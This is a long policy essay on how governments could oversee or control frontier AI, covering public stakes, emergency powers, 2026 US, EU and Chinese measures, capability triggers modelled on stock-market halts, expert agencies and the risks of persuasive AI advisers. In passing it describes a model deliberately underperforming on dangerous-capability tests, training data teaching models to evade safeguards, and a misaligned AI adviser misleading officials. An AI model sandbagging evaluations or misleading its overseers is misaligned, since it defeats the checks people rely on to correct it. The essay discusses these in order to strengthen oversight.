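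In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership. This pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the calls were always wrong. Few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons, for example.

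### A share of the profits

Partial public ownership has supporters in both parties. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump and Sanders were both open to it in June. When *TIME* later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". His model was the government's purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent government stake.

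The Intel deal gave the government no seat on the board, so a similar deal with an AI developer would give it a financial stake but no say in the company's decisions. The stake could even make officials less willing to intervene. In the autumn, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5 per cent stake worth $70 billion. If a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper.

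A golden share gives the government a veto over specified decisions even if it owns almost nothing else. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals for vetoes when public safety is in danger, alongside public management of computing capacity modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company from the 1930s. A veto over new training runs would give the government control over an important decision without requiring civil servants to run the research. The government would still need someone inside the company who could say which runs were dangerous.

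### Does the benefit depend on the government?

Whether public control would help depends on the government's competence, and the more control it takes, the more its competence matters. Suppose that competing private projects have a 60 per cent chance of producing aligned AI, and that a small group then seizes power in a tenth of those cases. The chance of avoiding both misalignment and a seizure of power is 54 per cent. A skilled government project that raised the chance of alignment to 75 per cent would improve on this only if fewer than 28 per cent of its successes led to a seizure of power. For a clumsy project that raised it only to 62 per cent, the limit would be 13 per cent. If government control lowered the chance of alignment below 54 per cent, it would do worse than the companies even with no risk of a seizure of power.

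These numbers are invented, but they show why a government would need both skill and restraint. Reporting and inspection require less of both. An incompetent regulator might ignore a report, which would change little. A corrupt one could leak it to a favoured company, which is bad but much less dangerous than commanding the best AI systems. Emergency powers fall in between, because officials could misuse them against a company that had offended the president.

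The Commerce Department, which would hold the emergency power under the FRONTIER Act, performed poorly in 2026. Records released in November showed that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of the chips had shipped by May. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia during a spying scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. A president who intervenes personally in who runs a chip company would probably also intervene in who runs a state AI project.

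These episodes make it unwise to assume that a public project would have the disinterested, expert management its supporters imagine. They don't show that companies should be left alone, since private control has its own failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. A reform that depends on good government to be safe should include limits that still work under a bad one, such as published criteria for an emergency order, an expiry date and quick court review.

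### What Washington did in 2026

The Trump administration began the year opposed to most AI regulation. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change. An executive order at the start of June set up voluntary reviews of models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint the next day, so it was already telling Congress what should replace a voluntary system.

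On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined its legal basis.

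This shows that the US government can get a model withdrawn within hours, faster than almost anything else governments did about AI that year. But officials used a law designed to keep technology from foreigners, so the order restricted access by citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by citizenship, an American criminal could have kept access while a British safety researcher on its staff lost it. The order also left American employees free to use the models to build the next ones. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but any developer would find it hard to comply with standards it had never seen.

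Secrecy was also a problem with the voluntary reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the largest AI companies in early August to clarify how the system would work, then kept the resulting framework private, and that smaller developers were unhappy. Officials may have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass, but a small company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what the reviewers want.

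In the White House Accord of 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the measures as largely voluntary and says that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord put no decisions under public control, but the companies might find their promise embarrassing to break. Anthropic and OpenAI have since presented their embedded evaluators as part of keeping it.

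Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the 120 days run from 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. By then, a developer moving at twice its old pace would have made eight months of progress at the old pace. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will consider whether to make companies notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

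In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He insisted that companies are responsible when their AI systems hack a website, and he made incident reporting a central priority. That is a sensible place to start, but three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the US government was still deciding how developers should report such attacks.

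### The Congress elected in November

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, overriding a veto of it would also take the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

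Wiblin thinks some measures could get that many votes. One would require companies to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from Chinese theft before training more powerful models. This would be a limited form of licensing, because a developer with poor security could not go ahead. Another would tighten chip export controls, and the leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Wiblin is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches.

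Congress can also act in ways that are hard to veto. It could put money for federal AI testing into a budget or defence bill that the president needs, and the Senate could reject unsuitable nominees for posts that deal with AI. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use and which safety tests they never published. Such hearings could supply some of the information that a reporting law would, without new legislation, but only when a committee knows what to ask.

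Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The audits would make the bill much more relevant to a fast takeoff, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the start of December. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which proposals would make it into a final bill. Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump might still be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day". For the same reason, a safeguard won by persuading him might not last long.

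Wiblin thinks all of this is inadequate without a slowdown, and guesses that winning a large enough majority would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. He therefore wants people to draft careful laws now. This is good advice even for someone who opposes a slowdown, since an angry legislature without a draft might pass something worse. A new House caucus on AI safety, with members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of serious incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

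### Europe, China and a joint project

The European Union has more legal authority over AI developers than the United States but less reach. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and restrict or recall them from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give companies that want European customers a strong reason to cooperate. But a developer in California could withdraw its newest model from Europe and keep using it for research at home, where a software-driven takeoff would happen.

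The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, and neither has gained any authority over the other's projects. Alongside the channel for reporting AI incidents, they announced a series of exchanges in September that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could still prevent a disaster if one government learned from its developers that a runaway AI system had caused a cyberattack, and used the channel to explain this before the other government retaliated.

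A multinational project would go much further, putting the most dangerous research under several governments at once. No single leader could easily turn the resulting AI against the others, which answers part of Forethought's objection. Building one from nothing would take a long time. European states signed the convention founding CERN, their joint physics laboratory, in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. An AI project could use existing data centres, so it might need only a year or two, but the partners would first have to agree on who could use the results and who could stop the work.

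Miotti wants governments to cooperate on an international ban on superintelligence instead. He argues that they could enforce it because large data centres are visible in satellite images and a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make such monitoring impossible within a few years. A ban and a joint project would both need inspectors whom rival states trust. Governments could start training those inspectors, and let them practise at one another's data centres, before choosing between the two.

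## Can institutions decide faster without deciding worse?

Trained inspectors are of little use if a minister takes three months to read their report. Governments can shorten such delays without making worse decisions, mainly by doing part of the work beforehand. They can settle who must report what, hire people able to interpret the reports, and agree on which events will trigger which responses. This works best for temporary, reversible measures. For permanent choices, such as who should control a superintelligence, saving time usually means leaving out people who ought to have a say.

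### Four stages of a response

A response to a danger has four stages. Someone in authority notices it, officials work out what it means, someone with the power to act decides what to do, and staff carry out the decision. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) makes a similar division, listing situational awareness, policy agility and incident response as key capacities.

Suppose a government takes 12 weeks to hear of an incident, 6 to understand it, 10 to decide and 4 to act, for a total of 32 weeks. An emergency law that cut the decision to one day would reduce the total to about 22 weeks. Requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours would reduce it to about 20, without changing how anybody decides. These figures are invented, but the 12 weeks matches the 84 days that passed before Australia's government heard about the Medicare portal.

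| Stage | Reforms that shorten it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Incident reports, officials inside companies, protection for whistleblowers | The developer may not have noticed either |
| Understanding | Expert staff, AI advisers | Experts may disagree, and advisers may mislead |
| Deciding | Triggers, drafted laws, delegated powers | The plan may not fit the emergency |
| Carrying out | Clear roles for agencies, emergency teams, rehearsals | A developer may be unable or unwilling to comply |

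American law does little for the first stage. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that can greatly speed up AI research. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, recommends secure channels for disclosures and legal protection for employees who report dangers. These measures matter most when managers know about a problem but don't disclose it.

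Speed at one stage can't make up for weakness at another. For instance, the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was very fast but poorly targeted.

### Deciding before the emergency

If triggers for action are set in advance, people can debate what to do while they still have time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests marking the start of an intelligence explosion as the point when AI has automated 50 per cent of machine-learning researchers' labour. Under Amdahl's law, research could then go up to twice as fast, which is the pace Anthropic uses as a warning threshold. It could go faster still if the researchers freed from the automated half helped with the rest.

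"Half of the labour" is hard to measure. At Anthropic, a trigger based on the share of code that AI writes would already have fired. A trigger based on the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision would not have fired, because that share was 26 per cent in August. It had risen by about five percentage points a month since March, and at that rate it would pass 50 per cent in January 2027. A government that adopted the trigger would have to specify which share it meant and who would measure it.

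It would also have to specify what happens next. Fist and colleagues, in their report for the Institute for Progress, want the government's AI testing centre to write guidelines with "if-then" commitments, in which reaching a certain level of capability or risk triggers a particular safeguard. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, and how a company could move staff and computing power to safer work without going bankrupt. Fist and colleagues don't ask anybody to commit to the guidelines yet, and think their main value is in making government and industry plan together. Such planning would help officials understand an emergency, but it would save less time on the decision, because a company could still dispute the plan when the emergency came.

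### How stock exchanges do it

Since 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day, American stock exchanges have had rules for halting all trading when prices fall sharply. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close before 3.25 in the afternoon, trading stops for 15 minutes. If it falls 13 per cent before that time, trading stops for another 15 minutes. A 20 per cent fall at any time stops trading for the rest of the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges had agreed the thresholds in advance, so they didn't have to debate whether to stop trading while prices were collapsing.

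The thresholds took several attempts to get right. The first was a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 12 per cent at the time. By October 1997 the threshold had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5 per cent. A fairly modest fall that month halted trading, and regulators soon switched to percentages. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 per cent below its previous close, much of it within minutes, but this did not trigger a market-wide halt because the threshold was then 10 per cent.

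In January 2016 China introduced stock trading halts, triggered by market moves of 5 and 7 per cent, to calm investors. But many apparently hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. The system closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system.

Triggers for AI could fail in all of these ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If a trigger were set at a fixed amount of computing power, a model trained at that limit two years later could match one that would once have needed nine times as much, so the trigger would come too late. A trigger based on a test of dangerous abilities might never fire if the model deliberately did badly on the test, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to. A developer close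 to a threshold might also start its next training run early, as the Chinese investors sold early.

Trading halts also have two advantages that AI triggers lack. Share prices are public and change by the second, whereas figures on automated research come from the companies, often months late. A 15-minute trading halt also does little harm, but pausing a training run for 15 minutes would achieve nothing. Governments could still borrow the graded design of trading halts. The first threshold might require daily reports, the second might bring in inspectors, and only the third would stop a project. Governments should use several measures, revise them at least every few months, and let a named official act when the measures have plainly failed to detect something.

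### Experts who are already in place

The government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and earlier recommended a staff of 184. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of $518 billion over a decade average about $142 million a day, so $84 million would cover about 14 hours of them.

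The institute considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the centre to report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, place staff inside frontier developers, and sign contracts with those developers to support safety research. The White House would also decide in advance what each agency handles. CAISI would supply technical assessments, while the agencies responsible for disease control, cybersecurity and finance would manage the risks in their own fields. Staff inside a company could notice trouble sooner, their warnings would reach a senior official without first going slowly up through the department, and agencies would not quarrel over who is in charge.

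Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* makes a broader case for such institutions. He doubts that a single law, treaty or technical breakthrough will settle the problem of AI, and expects institutions will have to make many decisions as the facts change. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress and now runs public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, so his agreement with the institute about CAISI's budget is hardly independent support.

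One of his examples is a reversal among safety researchers. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus was that developers should include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this can teach models to evade the safeguards the research describes. A law mandating the earlier advice would now require developers to do something many experts consider dangerous.

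Correcting mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If an institution faces 20 independent decisions and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 12 per cent. Raising its accuracy to 95 per cent increases that chance to 36 per cent. If accuracy instead stays at 90 per cent but the institution finds and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistake is 82 per cent. Repair doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal, as Yudkowsky expects. Watney accepts that some moments may call for decisive action, but his approach is much better suited to a takeoff that leaves time for repairs.

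He also wants policies ready for sudden political openings. Congress often does little about a subject for years and then a great deal at once. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Watney recommends drafting legislation beforehand, building support in both parties, and keeping a reserve of engineers who can quickly get security clearances. He would also create an AI equivalent of the board that investigates American plane crashes.

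### Do experts change decisions?

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Europe. The law automatically allowed a new drug onto the market if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate, and each finding restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children but few in the United States.

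Kelsey's knowledge made a difference because the law let a reviewer say no. An equally capable adviser without that power could only have objected. But people remember her because she was right, so we can't tell from her case how often politicians or managers overrule experts who are right.

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of the average effect. In a study published in 2021, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. So information can change what governments do, at least when the policy is cheap and few people object. Stopping a frontier developer's training run would be expensive and many would object, and there seems to be no comparable test of expert advice on AI.

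### The AI adoption gap

Governments could also use AI to understand events faster, but they have been slow to adopt it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) observes that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts belonged to the Department of Defense. She attributes the slow adoption to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and poor incentives. An official who tries something new may be blamed if it fails but gains little if it works.

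The same delay leaves an institution further behind when AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a ministry that is a year behind has systems that can handle tasks about a third as long as the best systems can. If it doubles every three months, the fraction falls to a sixteenth.

Vaintrob argues that governments should adopt AI faster because officials will otherwise be unable to keep up with AI-driven emergencies, elected institutions could lose influence to groups that use AI better, and waiting now makes a rush more likely later. After an embarrassing failure, agencies might install powerful systems with little testing. She recommends buying and testing AI gradually, and preparing teams of outside experts whom the government could borrow in an emergency. One reader objected that officials would still have to approve any outside solution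 and learn to use it during the crisis. Governments could do some of this work beforehand by signing contracts and rehearsing with the teams.

Federal agencies have made progress since she wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that adoption has sped up in recent years, but a handful of large agencies still account for most of it. A small agency facing an AI emergency could therefore be much less prepared than the overall figures suggest.

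80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more people to work on AI tools to improve forecasting and negotiation. It points out that a developer can build a fact-checking tool without anyone's agreement, whereas slowing dangerous research requires the consent of officials or companies. The duller work, such as persuading institutions to try the tools and solving their privacy problems, may be the most useful, because companies have commercial reasons to build good forecasting systems but fewer reasons to help a small regulator use them.

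### Objections to AI in government

One objection to governments buying AI is that it funds the companies whose race many safety advocates want to slow. This objection is weak against a few thousand subscriptions for officials, since private customers and investors provide far more money, but it is stronger against huge military contracts. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about the hype that its favoured tools might create, and suggests choosing tools that don't add to dangerous abilities such as long-term planning.

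AI could also make a bad government more effective. 80,000 Hours replies that most harmful decisions result from misunderstanding or poor coordination, and that truly malicious people are uncommon. That may be true of most officials, but a few malicious ones could do great harm with the best AI systems. Its other suggestion, to make the tools widely available, is more convincing. A legislature, a court and an opposition party with good AI advice would more easily notice how a president was using AI.

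Dependence is the most serious of these problems, because it could weaken the oversight that adopting AI is meant to improve. A ministry that can't function without one company's model will hesitate to order that company to switch the model off. Vaintrob warns that companies might use their position as suppliers to escape supervision or to influence the advice their systems give the government. To limit this, agencies could use models from several developers, keep enough expert staff to switch between them, and practise working without AI. They should never rely on a developer's own model to judge whether that developer is safe.

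Some critics also think governments lack the political will to regulate AI, not the competence. If so, better software will achieve little. But political will can appear suddenly after a disaster, while competence takes longer to build, which is a good reason to start with competence.

### Advisers that out-argue experts

An official who consults an AI system needs to be able to reject its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives some reason to worry that officials may find this hard. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again.

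The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Debaters who practised against the AI and studied its replies still lost to it. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

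The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When it had to write at human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

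These participants were paid to take an online survey, and the AI was instructed to change their minds. A minister with a team of specialists might resist better, and a well-designed AI adviser would set out the alternatives. But knowledge gave participants only limited protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

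When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections that are months away, but much less so for a minister who has to sign an order the same afternoon, when the effect is strongest.

AI advice therefore saves time safely only if officials still check it. If an official needs five minutes to check each claim, 37 claims take about three hours and 12 take one hour. A government could limit the length of AI advice, require a source for each important claim, and ask a model from another developer to argue the opposite case. It should be especially careful when deciding whether to restrict AI, because a misaligned AI adviser would have a reason to mislead it.

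### What slow procedure catches

*The 30-Day problem* defends some of the slowness of democratic government. Lorna Enow wrote it for the website of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government while she was a student there. She starts with a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Courts, legislatures and public consultation take longer than that, but she argues that they reveal risks that a rushed decision would miss. In China, she writes, COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined millions of people, who had no effective way to challenge the result.

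She also credits the EU's long deliberations over the AI Act with producing rules on bias, transparency and accountability. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* uses the same law to illustrate the drawbacks of delay. The Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept advancing, and the centre expects the law to be hard to amend.

The EU AI Act shows both the benefit and the risk of legislating slowly. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and the final law included such rules. If the EU had finished within a year, the law would have lacked them, and amending it might have taken years more. But legislators had time to fix the omission only because AI was advancing slowly enough for a three-year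 process to keep up, which it wouldn't be in a fast takeoff.

The Pentagon's deadline leaves too little time for outside review. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took almost four months to appear. On that timetable, the Pentagon could have been using a model for almost three months before the review came out. Speeding up outside reviews would help more than extending the deadline, provided that the Pentagon waited for the results before giving a model any dangerous task.

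### What governments can delegate

Enow suggests that elected representatives set the limits and let standing bodies of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. This suits decisions that are narrow, temporary and based on something experts can measure. An agency could be authorized in advance to preserve a company's records, send in inspectors, warn other governments, cut a compromised system off from the internet, or suspend one training run for 30 days. If the agency was wrong, the company would lose time and money, and the government could compensate it.

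Other decisions involve conflicts of values that no test result can settle, and Watney writes that these have to go through the democratic process. They include permanently banning a technology, nationalising a company, launching a military attack on a foreign data centre, distributing the wealth from superintelligence, and handing government powers to an AI system. Experts can prepare the options and estimate the consequences, but they have no particular right to choose between them. If there is no time for a legitimate decision, the better emergency measure is usually one that keeps the options open.

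Delegated power also needs a working end date. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends troops into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past that limit by arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities". An order suspending a training run could avoid this problem by lapsing automatically, so that the agency would need a vote to extend it, not just a new legal opinion.

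If the order ends automatically, a hazardous project could restart because the legislature is deadlocked. A court could be allowed to extend the order once, for a fixed period, if the agency showed that the danger remained. The agency would have to publish its reasons, including any AI advice it had relied on, as soon as it safely could, so that voters could judge the people who made the decision.
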